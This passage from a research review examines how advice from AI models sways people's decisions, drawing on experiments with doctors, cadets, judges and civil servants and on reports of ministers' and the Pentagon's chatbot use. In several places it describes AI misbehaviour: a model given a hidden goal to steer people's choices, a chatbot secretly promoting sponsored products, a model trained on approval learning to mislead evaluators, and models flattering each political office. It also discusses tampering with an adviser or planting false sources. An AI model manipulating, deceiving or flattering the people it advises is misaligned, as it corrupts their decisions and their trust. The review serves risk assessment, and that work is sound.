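When the model had the hidden goal, about 61% of financial choices changed for the worse, compared with 28% when it was neutral. (The paper's abstract gives 62% and 36%.) For emotional choices, the figures were 42% and 13%. The rates were almost the same when the model also had a list of psychological tactics, at 60% for financial choices and 42% for emotional ones. But the tactics may have made people more suspicious. In the financial tasks, 29% of people mentioned signs of an ulterior motive when the model had the list, compared with 13% when it had only the goal.

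Someone tampering with an official's AI adviser might therefore need to add only one line of instructions, and elaborate tactics might only increase the risk of discovery. However, participants in this experiment were choosing for an imaginary customer and had no money at stake. The products had no brand names, so participants could not draw on what they already knew. The count of harmful changes also included switches from one bad option to another, which helps explain why it was high even with the neutral model.

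### Steering a purchase

Shopping more closely resembles one way an official could be swayed, in which the supplier of an AI adviser slants its recommendations. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American readers of e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495, believing they would receive it. Software secretly marked a random fifth of the books on offer as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five leading models.

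| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

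Compared with the search page, the openly persuasive chatbot redirected about half of the people who would otherwise have picked an unsponsored book (38.8 ÷ 77.6). Talking to a chatbot made little difference in itself, so most of the effect came from the instruction to persuade. The warning and labels reduced the effect by an amount small enough to be due to chance. Hiding the intent to persuade cut the chatbot's added influence by about half, but fewer people then noticed any persuasion.

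The models rarely made up facts. They wrote about 67 more words on a sponsored book than on its rivals, and added caveats when describing the rivals. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the model criticized the alternatives, although the researchers did not vary these techniques at random. A procurement adviser could similarly favor one bidder without saying anything false, by writing two favorable pages about it and a cautious paragraph about each of the others.

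But the readers may not have cared much which book they got. When Salvi and colleagues offered them a dollar in place of the book, roughly two-thirds took the dollar, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. People who had talked to a persuasive chatbot kept their book about as often as the other participants, which the researchers take as a sign of real conviction. It could also mean that most readers had only a weak preference. The sponsored books were chosen at random from those that matched each request, so on average they were as suitable as the other matches. The experiment is good evidence that a biased adviser could sway an official's choice between two similar bids, where the official has little reason to resist, but much weaker evidence that it could get the official to accept a plainly worse bid.

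### Following advice without weighing the reasons

Officials also face choices with no correct answer to look up, such as whether to keep an awkward promise. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) tested whether people follow an AI's moral advice because its reasons convince them or simply because the AI gave it. In one dilemma, someone has agreed to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds a buyer online who will pay $300. Participants used a 100-point slider to mark what the person should do.

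In one experiment, 490 people first tried an adviser that was either useful or absurd. The absurd version answered a question about lazy teammates by recommending daily interpretive dance and potted plants. People rated it as far less trustworthy, but its later advice on the dilemma did not influence them detectably less than the useful version's did. This result is less reassuring than that of the earlier quiz, in which people followed Claude less after seeing it argue for answers they were confident were wrong. The quiz takers earned money for correct answers, which may have made them more careful.

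In another experiment, with 663 people, the adviser always recommended the self-interested option, such as selling the laptop to the higher bidder. People moved 6.9 points towards its advice when it only restated the dilemma and gave no reasons, and 6.9 points away when its reasons were nonsense, such as laptops becoming sentient. Good reasons had no detectable advantage over none, but they may have helped a little, since the published averages imply a shift of about 10 points with good reasons. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and then defer to it. If operators do the same, an attacker who controls their adviser only has to avoid giving obviously nonsensical reasons.

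Other studies differ on how much reasons matter. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reached the same result as Landes and colleagues, using a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save five. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), by contrast, AI recommendations with reasoning influenced moral judgements about as much as pressure from other people did, and recommendations without reasoning had less effect. Evidence also mattered a great deal in the conspiracy experiments, but those concerned questions of fact on which people already held firm views.

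Participants in the experiments by Landes and colleagues faced no real consequences, since they only moved a slider and the uncle was fictional. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested a decision about real money. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided in advance how much of any winnings to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with GPT-5.5 and others with another participant. They rated the AI as much more convincing and trustworthy than the human advisers, but its advice had no detectable effect on how much they chose to give. The average amount was £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice.

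AI advice may still be able to influence decisions about money. The researchers had told GPT-5.5 to advise, not to persuade, and it mostly went along with what people already wanted. 87% of the AI advisers endorsed the person's plan, compared with 47% of the human advisers. When the researchers asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity every time, but in conversation it suggested giving about £37 on average. The results also leave open that AI advice could have cut donations by as much as £10. The experiment does show that an official's praise for an adviser is poor evidence of the adviser's influence on them. An adviser that endorses a minister's plan may be popular and still do harm by leaving a bad plan unchallenged.

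### Persuasive explanations in decision tasks

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest in form to an operator's work. The team, led by a researcher at the US Army's research laboratory, gave 320 people short files on real individuals and asked them to judge, for example, whether a student would pass a course. Each file included a prediction from GPT-4o, which was correct about 70% of the time. Some people saw only the prediction, while others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

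People were about equally accurate in all four groups. They followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none. The increase was similar but less certain with the persuasive explanation. The extremely persuasive explanation did not clearly increase reliance, perhaps because its exaggerated language put people off.

Accuracy failed to improve because the explanations also led people to follow wrong predictions. If an adviser is right 70% of the time, and an explanation makes people follow its right answers 3 percentage points more often and its wrong answers 7 points more often, the two effects cancel out:

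change in accuracy = 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 7 = 0

With an adviser that is right 95% of the time, the same changes would raise accuracy by 2.5 points (0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 7). An organisation tracking its average accuracy would see an improvement, even though its staff had become more likely to follow the adviser when it was wrong. Average accuracy would be the wrong measure to track in a plant where one bad decision can cause a disaster.

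The participants received a flat $5, had no training in the task and lost nothing by being wrong. They learned the right answer after every case, which operators seldom do. They had no deadline, and those who read the extremely persuasive explanations took much longer to respond, even though the researchers started timing only once the whole text had appeared. An operator with two minutes to act on an alarm could lose some of that time to such an explanation, even if it didn't change their mind.

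## Experiments on professionals and operators who receive AI advice

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a current language model can persuade serving officials, military officers or plant operators. The closest evidence comes from studies in which professionals see a machine's advice and decide whether to use it. The participants know they are using a tool and expect it to help, so these studies apply mainly to AI advisers and are a poor guide to how professionals would treat an outside persuader. Most of the tools also gave one fixed answer and could not reply to doubts. A model that argued its case might have more influence, or less if arguing made people suspicious.

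### Cadets advised by a robot

Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, came closest to testing persuasion on officers. For three months, 62 American military cadets took part in command exercises with an assistant that gathered intelligence and checked targets. The assistant was a humanoid robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. The cadets then considered an imaginary war in which they had to divide the deaths between soldiers and civilians. Sacrificing all the soldiers would kill six million people, and sacrificing all the civilians would kill four million. The cadets could also choose one of three compromises between these options.

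After the cadets had chosen, the assistant recommended in writing the option with the fewest deaths overall, and 48% of them moved towards it. The robot was almost exactly as persuasive as the human adviser, although several cadets wrote that they didn't trust a machine's moral judgement. The assistant then recommended the opposite, protecting civilians, and 28 of the 30 cadets who had moved changed their answer again. Just over half of the 30 ended up back at their original answer.

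The first recommendation therefore had little lasting effect once the cadets heard the other side. An officer who acted on it immediately would not have heard the other side. The recommendations came from a script, so the experiment did not test a language model's skill. The cadets were also about 19 years old and knew that nobody would die. Many said they changed their minds because of the lower death toll. They could inspect that reason, so the result looks at least partly like rational persuasion.

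### Doctors who receive flawed advice

Medicine has the most useful experiments on bad advice, because researchers can write cases with known diagnoses and plant errors in the AI's answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. Half of the doctors had access to the model's real recommendations, and the rest to a version with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

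Doctors with sound advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with partly flawed advice scored 73.3%. The share of cases in which their first choice of diagnosis was correct fell from 90.5% to 76.1%, a gap of 18.3 points after statistical adjustment. Only half of the cases contained errors. If advice on the other half worked equally well for both groups, the gap on the flawed cases was about twice as large:

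18.3 ÷ 0.5 = 36.6 points

These doctors had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate their output critically. They could ignore the advice and had more than twelve minutes per case. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. It also had no group working without AI, so the gap arose partly because the second group was misled and partly because it missed good advice.

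Other experiments suggest that bad advice can be worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations made participants much less accurate than they were without AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises work by Jabbour and colleagues, who found that systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate and that adding visual explanations did not remove the harm.

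*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 trained doctors could consult partly flawed advice from a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. Those who also saw warning cues scored 7.6 points higher, which suggests that doctors without the cues were still accepting some of the errors.

### Wrong answers with supporting evidence

Doctors seem especially likely to accept a wrong answer when it comes with a source. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 exam questions, first on their own. They then saw an AI system's answer and passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether the passages supported the AI's answer and could change their own answer.

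The system raised the physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 cases the physician had been right and the system was wrong, and their behavior in those cases depended on the citations.

| Physician's view of the citations | Cases | Kept their own correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| No citation supported the system's wrong answer | 25 | 92.0% |
| At least one citation supported it | 23 | 34.8% |
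| All cases | 48 | 64.6% |

The physicians had good reason to pay attention to citations. When most of the physicians rating a question thought that at least one citation supported the system's answer, the answer was correct 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they thought none did. A careful official would also check the sources, but this check would fail if an attacker planted a false document among those an adviser reads, because the document would supply both the wrong answer and the citation for it.

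The 34.8% figure comes from only 23 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be from 17% to 53%. Chanda and colleagues also did not vary the citations at random, so a physician who already found the system's answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously.

### Why ordinary use looks safer

Bad advice has done much less damage in trials where nobody deliberately added errors to the AI's advice. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 5,264 readings by pathologists with AI assistance. In 477 of them, the pathologist changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one. In 32, the pathologist lost accuracy, and only 12 of those (0.2% of all readings) met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer.

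*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in real consultations. Some doctors saw patients who had used the chatbot, and the researchers could not reliably distinguish these doctors' notes from those of other doctors. This is evidence that the doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot. But the researchers tested for systematic differences, so they could have missed an occasional serious error.

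These results are compatible with the much worse ones from planted errors. The share of all decisions that bad advice spoils is:

share spoiled = share where the adviser is wrong and the person is right × share of those where the person gives way

In Chanda and colleagues' study, the first factor was 48 out of 736 decisions, or 6.5%. The physicians gave way to the AI's advice in 17 of those 48 (35%), which is 2.3% of all decisions. That is far fewer than the 110 wrong answers they corrected.

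In ordinary use, the first factor is small because good systems are rarely wrong, and it should shrink as models improve. But an attacker who controls an adviser can choose when it gives wrong advice. If the attacker waits for a decision that the official would otherwise get right, the first factor is 100% for that decision. The risk then equals the second factor, which was 35% for these physicians, or 65% when they thought a citation supported the wrong answer. A hospital or ministry could therefore measure a very low rate of harm for years and still be vulnerable to a single attack.

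More reliable systems may make people more likely to accept wrong advice. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. People who have rarely seen a system fail have little reason to keep checking it.

### Whether experience protects

In an older experiment, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) deliberately built up trust in this way. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

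| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the beginners when the suggestion was wrong, but they still got most of those mammograms wrong. The AI's error rate of 12 in 40 is much higher than a hospital would tolerate, and it gave the radiologists several chances to notice a problem. If an attacker needed only one error, the radiologists would have no earlier errors to warn them.

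Experience seems to reduce the influence of good advice as well. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that lists of possible diagnoses from a model helped less experienced doctors but not specialists in blood diseases. Biased lists markedly reduced the benefit. The specialists presumably already knew most of what the model could offer. Similarly, in the contest with expert human persuaders, the AI's lead was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue.

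Soldiers may resist bad advice better than civilians do. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a simple military task. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy by the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Participants who knew a little about AI were more prone to automation bias than those who knew a lot.

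Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original sample. In the easier rounds, where all the identifying features were at least partly visible, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the rounds with any AI advice, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. Among only the rounds with wrong advice, the estimates are 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences such as sex and knowledge of AI.

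Kahn and colleagues think that military education may explain the difference, but accept that they cannot prove it. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time chatbots had become familiar. The cadets also did much better in practice rounds (77% correct, compared with 52%), although the adjusted estimates account for this. Cadets are students who have not yet commanded anyone, so they may differ from serving officers in either direction.

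Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. The public barely distinguished between the two. The cadets' response was sensible, since testing is evidence of quality, but it could make them easier to mislead if an attacker tampered with a well-tested system.

### Civil servants, police officers and judges

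Public officials do not seem to follow algorithms blindly. In 2023 Alon-Barkat and Busuioc published three experiments in which people saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. In the first two, members of the public were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. However, they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

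The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants, who showed neither automation bias nor this selectivity. They took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert. If so, the protection might fade as officials forget the scandal. The study's test of automation bias also compares algorithms with human experts, so it would not detect people who trusted both too much.

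*‘Just like I thought’* tested Dutch police officers with a realistic mock-up of a system that predicts crime. The officers tended to trust and follow its recommendations when these matched their own professional intuition, and explaining the recommendations made no difference to their trust. An AI adviser would probably have little success pushing officers towards something they thought wrong, but it could make them surer of a mistaken hunch by confirming it. Likewise, a minister who already suspects that a dam is unsafe may accept a report slanted towards that view more readily than a minister who has just visited the dam and thought it sound.

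The first randomised field trial of a risk score in court covered 1,891 real cases and gave some judges a formula's assessment of the arrested person. According to the review *Man and machine* (2026), the judges followed its recommendations 70% of the time. But *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) found that the recommendations did not change how often judges made mistakes. The 70% figure also includes many decisions that judges would have made without the advice, so it doesn't measure how often the advice changed a decision.

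The review found little sign that judges rely too much on risk scores. One study it covers, by Stevenson and Doleac, found that the influence of automated recommendations declined over time. But risk scores give judges a number without an argument, so a language model that writes a persuasive paragraph might have a different effect.

In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to three groups. The first group received JudgeGPT, an assistant that draws on the country's laws and rulings, along with training in how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT with only general training, and the third received general training alone. A district with a typical share of judges in the first group resolved about 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%. Appeals fell slightly, which suggests that the extra speed did not lower the quality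 of decisions.

Judges mostly used JudgeGPT to clarify legal concepts and help with drafting. Appeals are a rough measure of error, because people leave bad rulings unchallenged when they lack money or time. *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026) measured accuracy directly, though with 66 law students in place of judges. With an assistant that quoted the original court filings, the students were 5.6% more accurate and 25.9% faster. Both experiments tested assistants designed to help, so they show that legal professionals can benefit from a good adviser, but not what would happen if someone tampered with it.

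### Rejecting good advice

People can also do harm by distrusting a machine that is right, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

Their own experiment appears to show that this failing is much more common than automation bias. They report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44% of rounds and the public in 45%. These figures are probably far too high. The 702 members of the public played five easy rounds each, and about 45% of rounds included AI advice:

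702 × 5 × 0.45 ≈ 1,580 rounds

The analysis covers 1,592 rounds, so it seems to include nearly every round with AI advice, even those where the advice agreed with the person's first answer. People who kept a correct answer in those rounds were not rejecting the AI's advice.

Chanda and colleagues' figures are easier to interpret because they count only cases where the physician and the system disagreed. In 171 cases the physician was wrong and the system was right, and physicians kept their wrong answer in 61 of them. In only 17 other cases did they abandon a right answer for the system's wrong one. Physicians therefore lost more correct answers by distrusting the system than by trusting it too much, mostly because the system was right much more often than it was wrong. If they had ignored the system, they would have avoided those 17 errors but missed 110 corrections.

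A 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues may show the same problem. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that 50 doctors scored 76% with access to a language model and 74% without it, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it. Some doctors may have dismissed good answers, but others may have asked poor questions and received worse answers as a result. Later trials have been more encouraging. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors improved with AI, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion, but doctors and AI together did not reliably beat AI alone.

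*Man and machine* describes a study by Angelova and colleagues of 62 judges, some of whom made better decisions than the algorithm they overruled. These judges seemed to use relevant details such as aggravating circumstances. Less successful judges were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which predicted little.

An organisation that simply told its staff to trust AI less would therefore protect them from an AI adviser that had been tampered with, but they would make more everyday mistakes. That could be a reasonable trade-off for missile launch decisions, where one error is catastrophic, but a poor one for routine diagnosis.

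### Decisions under time pressure

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how AI advice affects life-and-death decisions in a simulated drone mission, first with 135 people in a laboratory and then with 423 online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as an enemy or a civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could then change it before deciding whether to fire a missile.

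When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58% of the time in the first experiment and 67% in the second. Their accuracy in those rounds fell from 72% to 54% and from 65% to 41%. The robot had told them it could make mistakes, and the researchers had reminded them that errors could kill children.

This is strong evidence that uncertain people defer to machines, but it does not test the effect of time pressure. Although the images appeared only briefly, participants could take as long as they liked to decide. They were only about 55% confident in their first answers, and in the second experiment they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Nobody told them which of their answers were right, so they could not discover that the robot was guessing. Given what they believed, deferring to it was not foolish. They were also members of the public, and Holbrook and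 colleagues accept that the task does not resemble how armed forces identify targets.

The aircraft experiments imposed deadlines in every test round, so they show how people behave when hurried but cannot show whether the same people would have relied on AI less with more time.

Rosbach and colleagues studied how time pressure affects pathologists' use of AI advice in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024). *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a later study of the same kind of task, found that participants moved significantly further towards the AI's estimate when they were short of time. When the AI was wrong, their performance also fell by more than time pressure alone would explain.

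In *Stuck on Suggestions*, AI assistance also seemed to protect participants from some of the effects of hurrying. Time pressure clearly reduced their accuracy when they worked alone, but reduced it less when they had AI assistance. Relying more on an adviser increases both the benefit of good advice and the damage from bad advice. The paper also concludes that automation bias was not the main bias affecting its participants.

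Swaroop and colleagues found a weaker result in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023). When people made their own judgement before seeing the AI's advice, time pressure increased over-reliance only marginally. The researchers caution that this result probably depended on how rushed people were at each stage. Under time pressure, people were significantly faster if they saw the advice first.

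That gives designers of emergency systems a reason to display advice immediately. But an operator who sees the advice first may never form an independent opinion to compare with it. The organisation would also lose its usual way of measuring reliance, which requires an estimate from the operator before they see the advice.

On this evidence, haste increases reliance on AI, perhaps only modestly, although the average could again hide a few people who stop checking altogether.

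Time limits also matter when people judge a model's work. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave evaluators between three and ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. Further training the model on human approval raised the rate at which evaluators approved wrong answers by 24.1% on questions about long texts and 18.3% on programming problems. All the evaluators had a time limit, so the experiment cannot show how much a longer limit would have helped. Nobody had set out to make the model misleading, so an official's AI adviser could become more convincing when wrong without an attacker's involvement.

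### From experiments to a real emergency

How often people deferred to a machine varied widely between these experiments. Much of the difference may depend on how easily they could check its answer.

| Participants | What they could check | How often they gave way |
|---|---|---|
| West Point cadets | The aircraft's features, visible for a few seconds | About 8% of rounds with wrong advice |
| Dermatology physicians | Their own knowledge and the cited sources | 35% of cases where they were right and the AI was wrong |
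| Public in the drone simulation | Only their memory of an image they had glimpsed | 58% and 67% of rounds where the robot disagreed |

This comparison is rough because the three studies counted different things and tested very different people. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that automation bias increases as an AI's answer becomes harder to verify. An operator who can see through a window whether a valve is leaking can check the AI's answer much more easily than one who has only a screen.

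Each kind of experiment leaves out a different part of an emergency. Trials with planted errors can measure how often doctors accept a wrong answer, but no patient is harmed when they do, and a system that doctors trusted would not be wrong in half of its cases. Judges in field trials make decisions with real consequences, but researchers could not ethically give them false advice. Experiments with deadlines can isolate the effect of haste, but a ten-second limit on a screen doesn't reproduce the fear of being responsible for someone's death. Most of these studies also tested people alone, whereas a commander usually has staff who might object.

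A more direct test is possible, because control-room crews already train in simulators. Researchers could give experienced crews an AI adviser that was right in every drill for several months, then make it wrong once, in a drill that gave them two minutes to act. Some crews would face the same fault with no deadline, and others would face it with no adviser. Comparing the groups would show how much of the error came from the advice and how much from time pressure, and whether a second person in the room was enough to catch it.

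## Officials' use of chatbots and tests of the advice

Some ministers and much of the American military already use chatbots, so chatbots could influence officials by advising them. Journalists and researchers have learned far more about how many officials use these tools than about which decisions the tools affect.

### Ministers and civil servants

*Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, draws on public registers, press reports and freedom of information requests in Germany, Switzerland and the UK. Its most striking case is Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister. He told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often used chatbots, particularly Anthropic's Claude, for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts. He gives the chatbot some loose ideas, asks it to organise them and add two or three more, thinks about the answer and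 tries again, usually four or five times.

When AlgorithmWatch asked for Wildberger's prompts, his ministry replied that he had not used AI chatbots in his role as minister. That could be consistent with his own account if the ministry regards this kind of thinking aloud as private. But a minister's private thinking affects official decisions, and the reply leaves outsiders unable to see what Claude suggested. Wildberger's account shows that he regularly asks a model to add ideas of its own, which would give a slanted model many opportunities to influence him, though it doesn't show that Claude changed his mind about anything.

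*New Scientist* obtained the ChatGPT prompts of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. There were only seven, and they were fairly harmless. Kyle asked which podcasts to appear on, what "digital inclusion" meant and why small and medium businesses were slow to adopt AI. The government rejected later requests for broader lists as "vexatious", so nobody outside government knows whether Kyle's prompts were typical.

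British civil servants had their own chatbot, Redbox, which could search and summarise documents. In the summer of 2025 it had more than 6,000 users, who sent 30,000 messages a week, or about one each per working day. By October the government was closing it, partly because many departments could now use Microsoft's Copilot Chat for free. Redbox ran on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so civil servants depended on commercial suppliers even when they used the government's own tool.

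According to a better-known story, chatbots supplied the formula behind the tariffs that the Trump administration announced in April 2025. Observers worked out a formula that reproduced the figures, then found that several chatbots gave the same one when asked how to fix trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch repeats the story but calls it "admittedly unprovable". The match is weak evidence, because an official who wanted a simple formula could have arrived at it unaided. The chatbots' answers also included warnings that the formula was extremely simplistic. If the story is true, officials took a convenient answer and ignored the warnings, which is more a careless use of advice than a case of persuasion.

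### Military staffs

The largest figures come from the US Department of Defense, which launched a portal called GenAI.mil in December 2025 to give about three million service members, civilians and contractors access to commercial models. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, quotes a senior official who said in September 2026 that 1.7 million people had used the portal. About half a million seemed to use generative AI nearly every day. When the second Trump administration began, the department had about 80,000 users of generative AI.

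Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reports a higher number from another official that same week. If the two figures count the same thing, they can't both be right, because the number of users in one week can't exceed the number who have ever used the portal. On either figure, more than half of the department's staff have tried the portal. Some may have done so because they were told to. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* quotes a letter in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that he expected every member of the department to log in.

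Most of the documented use is office work. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that the military version of ChatGPT supports unclassified work with documents, including planning and policy. Officials told Harper they would extend the most advanced models to the secret and top-secret networks. Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, describes one way a model's text could influence people who never opened a chatbot, since members of Congress rely on such reports to oversee the military.

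The Pentagon had planned to offer Claude too. According to Vincent, Anthropic wanted contract terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and use in lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded access for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and in August 2026 a federal judge ruled that designation illegal. The dispute, which had nothing to do with the quality of the advice, determined which company's models half a million people now consult every day.

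The military also uses AI closer to the battlefield. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) gives the number of users of the military's AI-enabled battlefield management system, and *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that all Marine Corps commands gained access to it in October 2026. But "AI-enabled" covers much more than language models, so these reports do not show how many commanders take advice from one. The evidence that language models act as advisers is therefore strong for staff who write plans and briefings, but thin for officers who give orders.

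### Advice that changes with the recipient

AlgorithmWatch also tested chatbots' advice to officials, using the kind of request that a policy analyst might write. In one trial, it asked a model to answer two emails about regulating AI. One was from the office of Saskia Esken of the centre-left SPD, and the other was from the office of Friedrich Merz of the centre-right CDU. Both asked which position the evidence most strongly supported. The model wrote to Esken's office that the evidence favoured strong regulation, and to Merz's office that it favoured caution about sweeping regulation. It expressed medium confidence both times.

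AlgorithmWatch attributes the reversal to the change of politician. However, each email also said what the office already believed, and the analyst had asked the model to be as helpful as possible to each recipient, so the model may have been responding to the stated opinions rather than to the names or parties. Either way, asking for an "evidence-based" answer did not prevent the reversal, which is a problem for a minister who wants to know what the evidence shows.

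The trials were small, and AlgorithmWatch did not try to measure how often such reversals happen. Similar changes sometimes made no difference, and sometimes the chatbot pointed out that it was being asked to support an assumption.

A second trial changed only the stated source of an argument for nuclear power. The model rated the argument's strength at 0.78 out of 1 when it was attributed to an economics institute at a Swiss university, and at 0.58 when it was attributed to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which campaigns against nuclear power. The model's explanation for the lower rating was that such a group was very unlikely to take this position.

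Many people would reason the other way, since an argument that convinces a group's opponents is often a good one. If an engineers' association that had always defended a dam called for its closure, a minister should take the warning more seriously because of that history. There is some reason to doubt an unlikely attribution, which could be fake, but the model had been asked to rate the argument. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) describes a preregistered follow-up with five chat systems. The effect of naming a source depended on what the argument said, so a general preference for respected institutions could not explain it. An official would find it hard to predict which details in a prompt would change the answer, and some guidance for civil servants recommends adding details such as the name of the minister who will read the briefing.

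### Advice that leans towards the model's own view

In the email trial, the model told each office what it wanted to hear. A model could also steer everyone towards the same side. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, measured both tendencies in six models. They used 220 questions with no agreed answer, covering public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions, software choices and how far to trust AI. Each question had two opposing answers, and the researchers put it to the models in four ways, starting a new conversation each time:

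1. **Forced choice.** The model had to pick a side. The researchers asked six times and treated the result as the model's own position.
2. **Advocacy.** The user asked for the strongest good-faith argument for one side.
3. **Hypothetical.** The user said that someone had asked them the question, mentioned which side they leaned towards and asked for help thinking it through.
4. **Advice.** The user leaned towards one side and asked for the same help, but now had to make the decision personally.

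Two other language models scored every reply from −4 to +4. The researchers set the signs so that a positive score meant support for the side the model had picked in the forced choice. They then compared replies to users on opposite sides:

model's influence = (score when the user agrees with the model + score when the user disagrees) ÷ 2

user's influence = (score when the user agrees with the model − score when the user disagrees) ÷ 2

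Suppose a model's own position is that a dam should close. Its reply scores +3 when the minister leans towards closing the dam and −1 when the minister leans towards keeping it open. The model's influence is (3 − 1) ÷ 2 = 1 and the minister's is (3 + 1) ÷ 2 = 2, so the minister's opinion shaped the advice twice as much as the model's did. The model's and minister's influence would be 0 and 4 if the model always fully agreed with the minister, and 4 and 0 if it always gave its own opinion at full strength.

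In the advocacy test, all six models argued for either side almost as strongly as they could and showed almost no position of their own. They behaved very differently when users asked for help thinking through a policy question. Developers usually check for political bias with tests much like the advocacy test, so a ministry would learn little from their results about how a model gives advice.

| Model | Model's influence | User's influence | Replies that reached no verdict |
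|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% |

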